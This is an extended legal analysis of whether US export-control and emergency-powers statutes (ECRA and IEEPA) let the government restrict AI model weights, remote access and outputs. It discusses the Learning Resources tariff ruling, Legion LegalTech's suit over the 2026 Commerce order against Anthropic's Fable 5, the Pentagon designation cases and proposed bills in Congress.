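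In its comment on the proposal, the ACLU argues that the department ignored the word "information" in the statute, which Congress protected along with "informational materials". The ordinary meaning of information includes facts and data. The statute also lists tapes, microfiche and CD ROMs, which can store anything. The ACLU also doubts that anyone could apply the test consistently. Reporters have used location data from brokers to trace visitors to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein's island, and it is hard to say when that data became expressive.

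The ACLU has the better argument from the text, because Congress would have had less need to exclude controlled exports from the exception if the exception had never protected technical data. The department could reply that the exclusion still matters for expressive works with controlled contents, such as a missile manual.

The department's best argument is that, on the ACLU's reading, the president could not use IEEPA to stop a broker from selling soldiers' locations to China. The ACLU accepts that consequence and says Congress should deal with the problem, as it partly did in a 2024 law on data brokers. The department considers that law too narrow.

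The government's claimed power to define IEEPA's terms supports the expressive test less than it supports OFAC's much older "fully created" rule. The ACLU notes that the expressive test appeared thirty years after Congress last amended the exception, so courts have no long-standing practice to respect.

Model weights would fail the expressive test because they are not intended to communicate an idea. Published weights would have a much better chance of protection under the ACLU's reading, which covers raw data from scientific research even when the data is not expressive. The choice between the two definitions could therefore decide whether an emergency order can restrict open-weight models.

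Most outputs would have a stronger claim to protection than weights. A cover letter or an essay on the French Revolution is expressive in any ordinary sense. The government might argue that nobody intended to communicate the ideas in a machine-written text, but the rule is about the material and does not mention an author. An explanation of a software flaw should also be protected, because if "technical" excluded everything on a technical subject, a chemistry textbook would lose its protection.

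Programs are less likely to be protected, because code is functional whether it sorts invoices or breaks into a server. Many answers mix code with explanation, and the department's treatment of photographs suggests one way to handle them. The department exempted details that ordinarily accompany expressive material, such as the location embedded in a digital photo, but not unrelated data hidden in the file. By analogy, a few lines of code in a programming lesson could share the lesson's protection, but a complete hacking tool with a one-sentence introduction could not.

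The department's rule also adopts OFAC's "fully created" restriction, so passing the expressive test would not be enough. In the rule's example, a company uses data analytics to link several existing databases for a buyer. The department treats the combined version as an alteration that loses the exemption. The government could apply the same reasoning to a new answer that a model produces by combining five published articles.

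If a court accepted the expressive test but rejected the "fully created" restriction, the government could control weights and working attack code under IEEPA, but not ordinary prose. An order against all foreign use of a model would also restrict the prose. Since the exception also forbids indirect regulation, the government would have to explain why it could not limit the order to weights and attack code.

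### The emergencies already in place

A president might not have to declare a new emergency to restrict an AI model. The 2015 emergency over cyberattacks is still in effect, and Trump extended it for another year in a notice of March 24, 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026).

This emergency fits the government's concern about Fable 5 fairly well. It covers cyberattacks that come largely from abroad, and Trump's 2021 cloud order shows that a president can respond by regulating an American service the attackers use. Foreign hackers who rent a model to find software flaws pose much the same problem as those who rent servers.

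The president may use IEEPA only to deal with the declared threat, and a ban on all foreign customers goes well beyond the hackers covered by the 2015 emergency. The government could answer that it cannot identify hackers until it is too late. The cloud order dealt with the same difficulty by requiring identity checks first and blocking accounts only after specific findings. A similar order for AI models would fit that emergency much better than a worldwide ban.

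The 2019 emergency, as Trump first declared it, is a worse match. Executive Order 13873 lets Commerce block technology that foreign adversaries design, make or supply, and Fable 5 is American. The Harvard Law Review essay calls the order an "ill-fitting basis" because it concerns imports and requires officials to identify foreign adversaries. In its data proposal, the Justice Department likewise contrasted the order with its own rule on exports of data.

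Biden got around that limit by expanding the emergency to cover American data leaving the country. Another president could expand it again to cover foreign adversaries' use of American AI models. IEEPA requires a new declaration for a new threat, so a court might ask whether expanding the existing emergency is enough. The president could avoid that question by declaring a separate emergency, which requires little more than signing a declaration.

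Any emergency would still need a threat that comes substantially from abroad. The data rule shows how the government can meet this condition when it wants to control something American. The data belongs to Americans and sits on American computers, but the government identified the threat as foreign states' efforts to get it. Lutnick's stated concern about military intelligence services in China and Russia would meet the condition in the same way.

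The administration's other complaint, that Anthropic had been reckless, would not meet the Act's requirement of a foreign threat. A company in San Francisco that releases a model with weak safeguards is a domestic source of danger, and Americans can misuse the model as easily as foreigners can. An emergency order would have to focus on what particular foreigners might do with the model, so an order covering users in China would be easier to justify than one covering users in Canada.

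The Harvard essay concludes that IEEPA would have been an even weaker legal basis for the June order than the export rules. That may be right for a worldwide ban. But the essay's first reason, the exception for informational materials, also limits Commerce. The essay also notes that OFAC has no direct equivalent of an is-informed letter, but that is a procedural difficulty, and Trump's TikTok and WeChat orders show that a president can name individual companies. IEEPA is the stronger statute for controlling remote access, because it lets the government regulate a service to a foreign customer without showing that the model was exported.

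## Learning Resources v. Trump: the Supreme Court on emergency tariffs

On February 20, 2026, less than four months before the order to Anthropic, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that IEEPA does not let the president impose tariffs. An emergency order on an AI model would ban or license exports rather than tax imports, but it would depend on the same list of powers in § 1702, and several justices wrote about what else that list allows.

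### The tariffs and the vote

In early 2025 President Trump declared one emergency over illegal drugs from Canada, Mexico and China, and another over trade deficits. Under the first, he put a 25 percent tariff on most Canadian and Mexican goods and a 10 percent tariff on most Chinese goods. Under the second, he put a tariff of at least 10 percent on imports from every trading partner, with higher rates for dozens of countries. He changed the rates often. In about a week, one tariff on Chinese goods rose from 34 percent to 84 percent and then to 125 percent, which brought the total on most Chinese goods to 145 percent.

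Two small businesses sued in a federal district court in Washington, and five others sued in the Court of International Trade along with 12 states. The Supreme Court heard the cases together. It ordered the first, *Learning Resources v. Trump*, dismissed because only the trade court could hear such a suit. In the second, it affirmed a lower court's decision against both sets of tariffs, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) explains.

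The vote was 6–3. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the main opinion. Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined all of it, and Justices Sotomayor, Kagan and Jackson joined most of it. Justices Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito dissented.

### "Regulate" and "importation"

The government based the tariffs on two words in § 1702, which lets the president "regulate" the "importation" of property in which a foreigner has an interest. Roberts wrote that the two words, which are separated by sixteen others, "cannot bear such weight".

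Roberts pointed out that IEEPA's list of powers does not mention tariffs or duties, although Congress has consistently used such words when it wanted a president to set tariffs. To regulate something normally means to control it by rules, which is different from taxing it. For example, the Securities and Exchange Commission may regulate the trading of securities, but the government conceded that the agency may not tax the trades. Roberts added that IEEPA lets the president regulate "exportation". The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so if "regulate" included taxing, part of the statute would be unconstitutional.

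"Regulate" is one of the list's nine verbs, which include "block", "nullify" and "prohibit". Roberts described them all as ways of "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". None of them raises money, and in almost 50 years no president had used IEEPA to impose a tariff. Roberts declined to say how far the power to regulate imports extends in other respects.

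Justice Kagan made the point about neighboring words by counting the powers in the statute. Its nine verbs and eleven objects, such as "use", "transfer" and "importation", combine into 99 powers. If "regulate importation" included tariffs, it would be the only one of the 99 that raised revenue. The others let the president penalize, restrict or control foreign commerce, and she thought import quotas and quarantines would fit well among them.

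Justice Jackson relied on the congressional committee reports on the law. The Senate report described the power "to control or freeze property transactions where a foreign interest is involved". A lab could quote that description against an order whose real purpose was the safety of an American product, though controlling a foreign customer's subscription would still fit the description.

In the main dissent, Justice Kavanaugh argued that tariffs are a traditional way to regulate imports. President Nixon imposed a 10 percent tariff on most imports in 1971, and his lawyers later defended it under the Trading with the Enemy Act. An appeals court upheld the tariff two years before Congress reused that act's language on regulating imports in IEEPA. In 1976 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that a law letting the president "adjust" imports allowed fees on foreign oil. Kavanaugh also found it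 odd that a president could ban every import from China but could not charge $1 on them.

Roberts replied that a tariff is not a milder version of a ban, because its purpose is to collect money from American importers. He also thought that a single appeals court decision could not settle what Congress meant in 1977, and that the oil case concerned a law with broader wording.

### The major questions doctrine

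Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, but only Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part of his opinion. Under the doctrine, officials who claim a power of great economic or political importance must show that Congress clearly gave it to them. A vague statute that could be read to include the power is not enough.

Barrett once explained the idea with a babysitter story, which Gorsuch discusses in his opinion. A parent hands the babysitter a credit card and tells her to make sure the kids have fun. She takes them to an amusement park for two days, with a night in a hotel. The kids have fun, but most parents would have expected her to ask first.

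The Court had already used the doctrine to stop a vaccine mandate covering 84 million Americans and the cancellation of $430 billion in student loans. The tariffs were bigger, and the government itself cited projections that they would reduce the deficit by $4 trillion. Roberts also noted that other trade laws limit the size or duration of the president's tariffs, or require an investigation first. If the government was right about IEEPA, a president could avoid all those limits by declaring an emergency.

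The justices disagreed about why the doctrine exists. Barrett sees it as part of reading a law sensibly, because a reasonable reader expects Congress to make the biggest decisions itself. Gorsuch sees it as a rule that protects Congress's power to make laws and applies even when the broad reading of a statute is the more natural one. He traced it to cases such as a 1786 English ruling that a company of knife makers could not seize badly made forks because Parliament had not expressly given it that power.

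Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought the major questions doctrine was unnecessary because ordinary methods of interpretation gave the same answer. The dissenters accepted the doctrine but thought Congress had clearly authorized tariffs. Only three justices therefore used the doctrine to reject the tariffs, so it is not part of the Court's holding, which makes it harder for an AI company to rely on the decision.

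### Export bans

An order against exporting a model would have much more support in the statute's text than the tariffs did. Its list includes both "prohibit" and "exportation". Congress also named licensing as a method, allowing the president to act "by means of instructions, licenses, or otherwise".

Justices on both sides treated bans as a normal use of IEEPA. Roberts wrote that it allows the president, for example, to block imports and prohibit transactions. He cited a 2001 order blocking diamonds from rebels in Sierra Leone and a 1995 order prohibiting dealings with people who threatened the Middle East peace process. Kavanaugh wrote that nobody disputed that the president could impose quotas on a country's goods or ban them.

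These remarks do not bind later courts, because nobody in the case challenged a ban. But IEEPA applies the same verbs to imports and exports, and it is hard to see why a president could stop all trade in one direction but not the other. Past practice also supports the government, since several presidents used IEEPA to keep the entire export control system running.

Kagan's list of 99 powers also supports the government's case for restricting remote access to models. The government could bar a lab from answering the developer in Toronto by prohibiting "transactions involving" the developer's subscription, without calling the answer an export.

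Justice Thomas argued in a separate dissent, which no other justice joined, that Congress may give the president very broad power over foreign trade. He relied on laws such as a 1794 act that let President Washington keep all ships in American ports whenever he thought public safety required it, unless Congress was in session. The act shows that Congress was leaving decisions about stopping trade to presidents long before IEEPA.

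Under the ruling, the president could not use IEEPA to ban a lab from serving foreign customers and then offer it a license in return for, say, 10 percent of what those customers paid. The government would be using IEEPA to raise revenue, which six justices said it cannot do. The payment might also be an unconstitutional tax on exports.

### Licensing a whole industry

A lab would argue that a worldwide license requirement is very different from a ban on trade with an enemy. Every American AI developer might need the government's permission to sell its main product to most of the world, on conditions that officials could change at any time. Roberts complained about how often Trump had changed the tariffs, and the lab could point out that Lutnick sent Anthropic three different letters in less than three weeks.

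Gorsuch discussed four clues that help courts decide whether Congress clearly granted a power, and they give mixed results for an AI order. One is whether the government is using an old law in a new way. IEEPA dates from 1977, and a worldwide license requirement for an AI model would be a new use of it. But the government has already used it to ban particular services, as when the Treasury banned some cloud services to Russia.

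Another clue is how the executive branch has read the law. The Treasury has interpreted "property" to include services and contracts, which supports an order about subscriptions. Courts also ask whether the decision suits the official's expertise. The president's expertise plainly covers keeping hacking tools away from foreign spies, but less obviously extends to deciding how well a chatbot's filters must work. Expertise is not decisive, since Gorsuch agreed that tariffs were within the president's expertise and still voted against them.

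The last clue is the statute's wording, which may make a flat ban on exports easier to defend than a less harsh order. A ban rests on specific words. A system that lets labs serve foreigners only if they test their models, monitor users and report to the government has to rest partly on "regulate", which Roberts thought was broad enough to describe much of what governments do every day. The government could answer that if it may refuse a license, it may also attach conditions to one. Roberts rejected a similar argument about tariffs, but only because tariffs raise revenue. Safety conditions do not, so the argument would be more persuasive here, at least for conditions that deal with the foreign threat.

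The industry's size would also matter. The vaccine case involved 84 million people, and Anthropic said it had deployed its model to hundreds of millions of people. Many of those users live abroad, but Americans also lost access in June.

The lab has a more promising argument that does not depend on the doctrine. Kagan objected that tariffs under IEEPA would make the careful limits in the trade laws pointless, since any president could get around them by identifying a foreign threat. Roberts made much the same objection, so six justices accepted some form of it. ECRA also has careful limits, such as the interagency process for emerging technologies in § 4817. The lab could argue that Congress would not have required that process if the president could impose the same control by declaring an emergency.

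The comparison with tariffs is imperfect, because IEEPA expressly mentions exports but not tariffs. Congress also knew about IEEPA's export powers when it passed ECRA, and it left them in place. A court would therefore probably uphold an emergency ban on serving a few hostile countries. It would be much more likely to strike down a permanent licensing system for every American lab and foreign customer.

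### National security and foreign affairs

The government argued that the major questions doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs, where Congress usually wants the president to have room to act. Kavanaugh agreed, writing that the Supreme Court had never applied the doctrine in that field.

Roberts rejected this exception for tariffs. The Constitution gives the peacetime tariff power to Congress alone, so there was no presidential power for the Court to respect. He also refused to make an exception for emergency laws, quoting Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". But he left open whether the foreign-affairs exception applies beyond tariffs, with the phrase "whatever may be said of other powers that implicate foreign affairs".

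Gorsuch would ask whether the Constitution gives the president his own power over the matter. If it does, as with commanding the armed forces, the doctrine might apply less strongly. This test helps the government only to a limited extent with AI exports, because the Constitution assigns foreign commerce to Congress. A wartime order to keep a model from a foreign army would be more closely tied to the president's own powers than a peacetime order covering all customers.

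Three justices would exempt foreign affairs from the doctrine, three applied it to tariffs without deciding whether it applies to other powers, and three did not use it. Neither a lab relying solely on the doctrine nor a government relying solely on the foreign affairs exception could count on a majority.

Some scholars argue that courts already relax the major questions doctrine for national security. *Major Questions Doctrine, Foreign Affairs, and the New Economic Statecraft*, a June 2026 Harvard Law Review note, acknowledges that presidents have usually won these cases but argues that the courts interpreted the statutes in the normal way and did not simply defer. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), which concerned the settlement of the Iran hostage crisis, the Supreme Court held that IEEPA let the president cancel claims on frozen Iranian assets but did not let him suspend Americans' lawsuits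 against Iran. The court that upheld Nixon's tariff warned that it was not approving different tariffs in the future.

These cases show that the government must find its power in the text even when national security is involved. They are weaker evidence that courts apply this requirement strictly, since the president won both. In *Dames & Moore*, the Court even upheld the suspension of the lawsuits, relying on Congress's long acceptance of similar settlements. The note also cites the student-loan case and a case about a pandemic eviction ban as touching on foreign affairs, which is unconvincing because they were about Americans' debts and rent.

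The note's most useful idea is its distinction between traditional sanctions and orders that invoke national security to reshape an American industry. Traditional sanctions put pressure on foreigners in a particular crisis, as when President George H. W. Bush imposed an embargo on Iraq after it invaded Kuwait. The note accepts that long practice may justify reading the president's powers generously in such cases, but argues that courts should apply the doctrine fully to orders that reshape an industry. One of its examples is Trump's 2018 steel and aluminum tariffs, which he imposed even though the Defense Department did not think that imports threatened its supplies.

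An AI order could be of either kind. An emergency order limited to the danger Lutnick named in June, which was use by hostile military intelligence services, would resemble a traditional sanction. The usual reasons for deferring to the president, such as secret information and the need for speed, would then apply.

But if a president used IEEPA to get every lab to make promises like those Anthropic made before Lutnick withdrew the controls, the order would look more like regulation of an American industry. The government would have to explain how each promise dealt with a threat from abroad.

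### Orders under ECRA

The tariff ruling does not directly affect orders under ECRA, including the one Anthropic received, because the Supreme Court interpreted a single provision of IEEPA and ECRA separately grants power over exports.

Learning Resources could still matter indirectly, because courts can apply the major questions doctrine to any statute. The doctrine would give a lab little help if Commerce required a license to copy the weights to the Toronto server, because ECRA clearly covers sending an item abroad. It would be more useful against a license requirement for the Toronto prompt, where the lab could argue that Commerce was claiming a power over hundreds of millions of users that nobody had previously found in the 2018 law. The government would reply that export controls concern foreign affairs. The lab also could not count on more than three justices to apply the doctrine.

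The Toronto prompt does not obviously fit ECRA's definition of "export", so the lab might do better with Kagan's method of reading a statute's words in their ordinary sense and in context. The lab would also like to cite the Remote Access Security Act, but that bill has not become law, and Roberts compared IEEPA with laws that Congress had passed.

The lab would also have a harder time getting a court to hear its argument than the companies that challenged the tariffs did, because ECRA limits judicial review. It could raise the argument as a defense if the government tried to punish it for serving foreign users without a license, but it would first have to take the risk of disobeying the order.

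## Legion LegalTech v. United States and what followed the order

Anthropic complied with the June 2026 order and negotiated, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued on June 23, eleven days after Lutnick's letter. It filed *Legion LegalTech v. United States* in the federal district court in Washington, which had earlier heard Philip Karn's encryption case and TikTok's. The suit gave a judge the chance to decide whether a company exports a model by letting foreigners use it remotely. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, and no published account reports a ruling.

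### An American company with developers in Canada

Legion, a San Jose company, makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Its software team includes Canadians who work from Canada. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports that Legion claimed in its complaint a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, which it called integral to building and running its platform.

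Legion sued under ECRA, IEEPA and the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). It asked the judge to set the order aside and said it would seek a preliminary injunction in the meantime. The defendants include Lutnick, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*. Anthropic is not a party and told reporters only that it was grateful to the administration for working to resolve the matter.

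Legion's developers were in nearly the same position as the developer in the Toronto prompt, except that their American employer held the account. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Legion argues that neither ECRA nor the EAR's definition of "export" easily supports treating cloud access as a release of the model.

Legion's situation also shows how a control on access differs from a control on outputs. If Anthropic had been able to block only foreign users, a Legion engineer in San Jose could have asked Fable 5 for code and emailed it to a colleague in Canada. Lutnick's letter required Anthropic, not Legion, to get a license, and the code would not have contained the model. Under a control on access, the colleague could not have used Fable 5 but could still have received the code it wrote. A control on outputs would have had to cover the email as well, and nothing in the published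 parts of the letter suggests that Commerce wanted that.

### IEEPA's limits in an ECRA case

In paragraphs 80 to 84 of its complaint, Legion argues that Fable 5 and its outputs are informational materials, which IEEPA exempts from presidential control. Lutnick's letter, however, cited ECRA and the EAR. The ACLU's *Amended Complaint* (2025) in the Maine case over the International Criminal Court uses the same exception, but against an order that explicitly relies on IEEPA.

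Legion can connect IEEPA to the case through § 4813(b), which carries IEEPA's exceptions over into ECRA. Without that provision, the government could answer that IEEPA is irrelevant. Neither the press reports nor the Harvard essay says whether Legion's complaint cites § 4813(b).

Invoking IEEPA's limits also makes it harder for the government to change its legal basis. If a judge found that ECRA does not cover remote access, government lawyers might fall back on the president's emergency powers under IEEPA. They would face two obstacles: courts usually judge an agency's action by the reasons it gave at the time, and IEEPA requires a foreign interest. Legion's Canadian employees, unlike a Canadian subscriber, have no contract with Anthropic, so the government would have to argue that using their employer's account gives them an interest in it.

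The government could answer the informational-materials argument with *Amirnazmi* and its rule about material made to order. But a judge in Washington does not have to follow that ruling, and Judge Nichols, of the same Washington court, rejected the rule in the TikTok case.

Legion's own business helps the government's case a little. Its developers were using Fable 5 to build software, so much of what they received was presumably code, which the government would call functional. A draft contract or a case summary is more plainly information, and a lawyer could compare it to a page from a legal reference book.

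The government could also cite the exception's limit for controlled exports, although a broad reading of that limit would leave § 4813(b) protecting almost nothing. No court has decided whether a model's answers qualify as informational materials, and Legion would still have to persuade the judge that they do.

### Suing over someone else's license requirement

A federal court can hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, meaning an injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling would probably fix. Legion's injury is clear, since it said it had lost "the latest tool at the centre of its development" and its engineers could not work as before.

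Causation is a little harder to show, because the letter regulated Anthropic rather than Legion. The Canadians lost access as a direct result of the order, but the Americans at Legion lost it because Anthropic turned the models off for everyone. The government could blame Anthropic for that part of the harm.

This objection would probably fail. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), the Supreme Court let fuel producers challenge emissions rules that applied to carmakers, because the rules would predictably reduce fuel sales. Anthropic's shutdown was a similarly foreseeable response to an order that took effect at once and required it to know each user's nationality. The TikTok creators in *Marland* also won an injunction against bans that applied to other companies. Even if a court disagreed about the American staff, Legion could rely on the harm to its Canadian developers.

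Legion's standing probably did not extend to Mythos 5. The contract right it described was for Fable 5, and Anthropic had offered Mythos 5 only to selected partners.

To get an injunction, Legion would have had to show irreparable harm as well as standing. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and argued that it could never regain competitive ground lost during the shutdown. The government could reply that Anthropic's other models were still available. Courts tend to want evidence that a company will fail, such as lost customers or dwindling cash, before they treat a temporary loss of business as irreparable.

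### What ECRA leaves for a judge

Legion's APA claim is the most conventional of the three, but the hardest to keep from being dismissed. Because 50 U.S.C. § 4821 exempts Commerce's functions under ECRA from the APA, Legion cannot use the APA to argue that Commerce ignored evidence or overlooked a less drastic option, as TikTok successfully did in 2020.

Legion could reply that an order beyond Commerce's powers is not a function "under" ECRA. A court would probably reject that argument, because almost anyone challenging an agency can say that it exceeded its powers, and accepting the argument would leave the exemption with little effect.

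Constitutional claims are more likely to survive. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court declined to read a statute as barring them unless Congress had clearly said so. Judge Richey took a similar approach in Karn's case, refusing to review the State Department's classification of the diskette but deciding Karn's free-speech claim. Legion's reported claims are all statutory, though it could have asked to add a claim that its American staff have a First Amendment right to receive the model's answers.

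A plaintiff can also argue, without using the APA, that an official acted *ultra vires* ("beyond the powers"). These suits traditionally name the official, so it helps that Lutnick is a defendant. But the standard is very demanding. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company argued that ECRA did not let Commerce restrict exports to it over human rights abuses in Xinjiang. The D.C. Circuit, whose rulings bind the court hearing Legion's case, held that the company was unlikely to show an error extreme enough to win.

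The Supreme Court restated the test in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025). The agency must have acted entirely outside its powers and contrary to a specific prohibition in a statute. Under that test, a judge could think Commerce had misread the word "release" and still rule for the government, because misreading a definition is an ordinary legal error.

Section 4813(b) gives Legion something closer to a specific prohibition, since it bars Commerce from controlling certain items. IEEPA's exceptions may therefore matter more in an ECRA case than they first appear to. But the violation must also be clear, and it is far from settled whether a chatbot's answers are informational materials.

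IEEPA has no equivalent of § 4821, so a plaintiff can bring an APA claim against the department that carries out an emergency order, as TikTok did, but not against the president. The government might prefer ECRA for an order on AI models, even where IEEPA's text fits remote access better, because a company challenging an ECRA order would have to show a much more serious mistake.

### After the models came back

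Anthropic began restoring access on July 1, eight days after Legion sued. Legion then had its model back, and no order remained for a judge to set aside or suspend. Federal courts normally dismiss a case as moot once a ruling would no longer make a practical difference. A claim for money could have kept the case from becoming moot, but the reports mention only requests to lift the order.

One of Legion's two arguments against dismissal would have been the rule on voluntary cessation. Defendants who stop the challenged conduct after being sued cannot avoid a ruling unless they show that the conduct is not reasonably likely to recur. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government had taken a man off the No Fly List and declared that it would not return him to it based on the information it then had. The Supreme Court unanimously found that insufficient. Lutnick offered less reassurance, because in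 his June 30 letter he expressly reserved the right to bring the license requirement back.

The government could answer that it withdrew the order because Anthropic had trained a new classifier and made commitments to Commerce, and that a future order would depend on new facts. Courts are often readier to believe officials than private defendants who say they have changed course. But Commerce never conceded that it lacked the power to issue the order, so Legion has the better argument that the same legal dispute could arise again.

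Courts also make an exception for disputes that end too quickly for a ruling and are likely to affect the same plaintiff again. The order lasted less than three weeks, which is too short for a full lawsuit. It is less certain whether Legion would face another order. Anthropic has already released newer versions of Fable, and a court might see an order on Fable 5 as out of date. But AI companies replace models so often that an order naming particular models will usually be out of date before an appeal is over.

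The Next Web wrote on June 24 that the government had not yet responded to the suit. Later accounts do not report an answer, an injunction ruling or a dismissal, so the current status of the case, No. 1:26-cv-02225, is unknown.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Two courts ruled in 2026 on other restrictions the administration had placed on Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. On February 27, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with the company and began designating it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might expose the government to spying or sabotage.

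Hegseth used two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on August 27. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it due process and violated the APA.

Lin gave weight to officials' conduct. A few days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply its models, which would have meant treating the company as essential to national security. Immediately after the designation, the Pentagon was still negotiating a contract with Anthropic. The government's only written justification was a four-page memorandum, written after officials had announced two of the three measures.

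The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on September 25, voting two to one to uphold the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Hegseth had raised the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down during military operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority found enough evidence for the designation and rejected the free-speech and due-process claims. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

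Both disputes continue. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company warned that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* lists the government's appeal of an earlier injunction by Lin as still open at the Ninth Circuit in October.

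These rulings concern military purchasing, so neither decides what Commerce can do under the export laws, but they give some idea of how Legion's case might have gone. Lin's ruling relied heavily on the APA, which ECRA mostly prevents Legion from using. She rejected one main claim, that officials had acted *ultra vires*, and Legion would have had to depend on that kind of claim. Her findings on retaliation and due process rested on the Constitution, so Anthropic might use similar arguments against an export order, but a customer would find that harder.

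An appeal in Legion's case would go to the D.C. Circuit. In April, that court refused to suspend the designation while Anthropic's case continued. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the Pentagon's need for AI during an active military conflict. Legion is a much smaller company, and the government would have made a similar comparison. But when an order takes a commercial product away from hundreds of millions of people, the harm is harder to describe as limited to one company.

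The government conceded before Lin that Anthropic's technology was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model. That concession is of limited use to critics of the export order because it arose in a dispute about whether Anthropic could sabotage its own product. Lutnick's letter was about what foreign military intelligence services might do with a model that worked as intended.

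### Commitments and an unpublished framework

Commerce replaced its order with promises Anthropic had made about security and future models. The promises are not a license, and nothing published about them distinguishes weights from remote access or outputs. Commerce enforces them by threatening to reimpose the license requirement, but no court has tested that requirement's legal basis.

The administration was also working on a broader system. In June, Trump issued Executive Order 14409, on AI innovation and security. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes what the administration had built by October as a "de facto" licensing system for AI models. As of October 13, the administration had not published the framework, and outsiders did not know which models it covered or who was allowed to read it.

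Anthropic says government testers examined Fable 5 before its launch, even without a licensing system. A licensing system that makes the developer wait for approval goes further, because it lets the government delay the release for everyone.

Delaying a model's release lets the government avoid the question in Legion's suit of whether answering a prompt exports the model. But neither ECRA nor IEEPA clearly authorizes the government to hold back releases in general, since both require some foreign connection. Unless the government can rely on another statute, the framework depends on companies agreeing to it.

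Companies have reason to agree, because Commerce showed in June that it could take a model off the market in an evening. Their agreement also makes a court ruling less likely. A developer that accepts a delay has no license denial to challenge, and its customers may never learn that a review caused the delay.

Conner also asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The June order did prevent this, cutting off Britain's AI Security Institute while it was evaluating the models, according to The Next Web. An arrangement meant to find dangerous flaws would be less useful if it excluded one of the most experienced groups of testers.

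### The proposals in Congress

Three proposals in Congress would give the federal government statutory power over advanced models, though none was law in early December. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The government would not have to show an export to use that power, but the power applies to models, so its effect on weights, access and outputs has to be inferred.

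Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the government block a dangerous model without setting binding federal safety standards. A block on the whole model would stop the developer from distributing the weights or selling remote access.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. If "release" includes both publishing the weights and opening the model to customers, the government would have power over both. If it means only publishing the weights, the government's power over remote access would remain unclear, as it is under ECRA.

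The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would also let the government block models, which would likely have the same effect on weights and access. It comes closest to regulating outputs because it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Courts could then address some harmful outputs after the fact, but the liability provision would not require a license before a model answers a foreign user.
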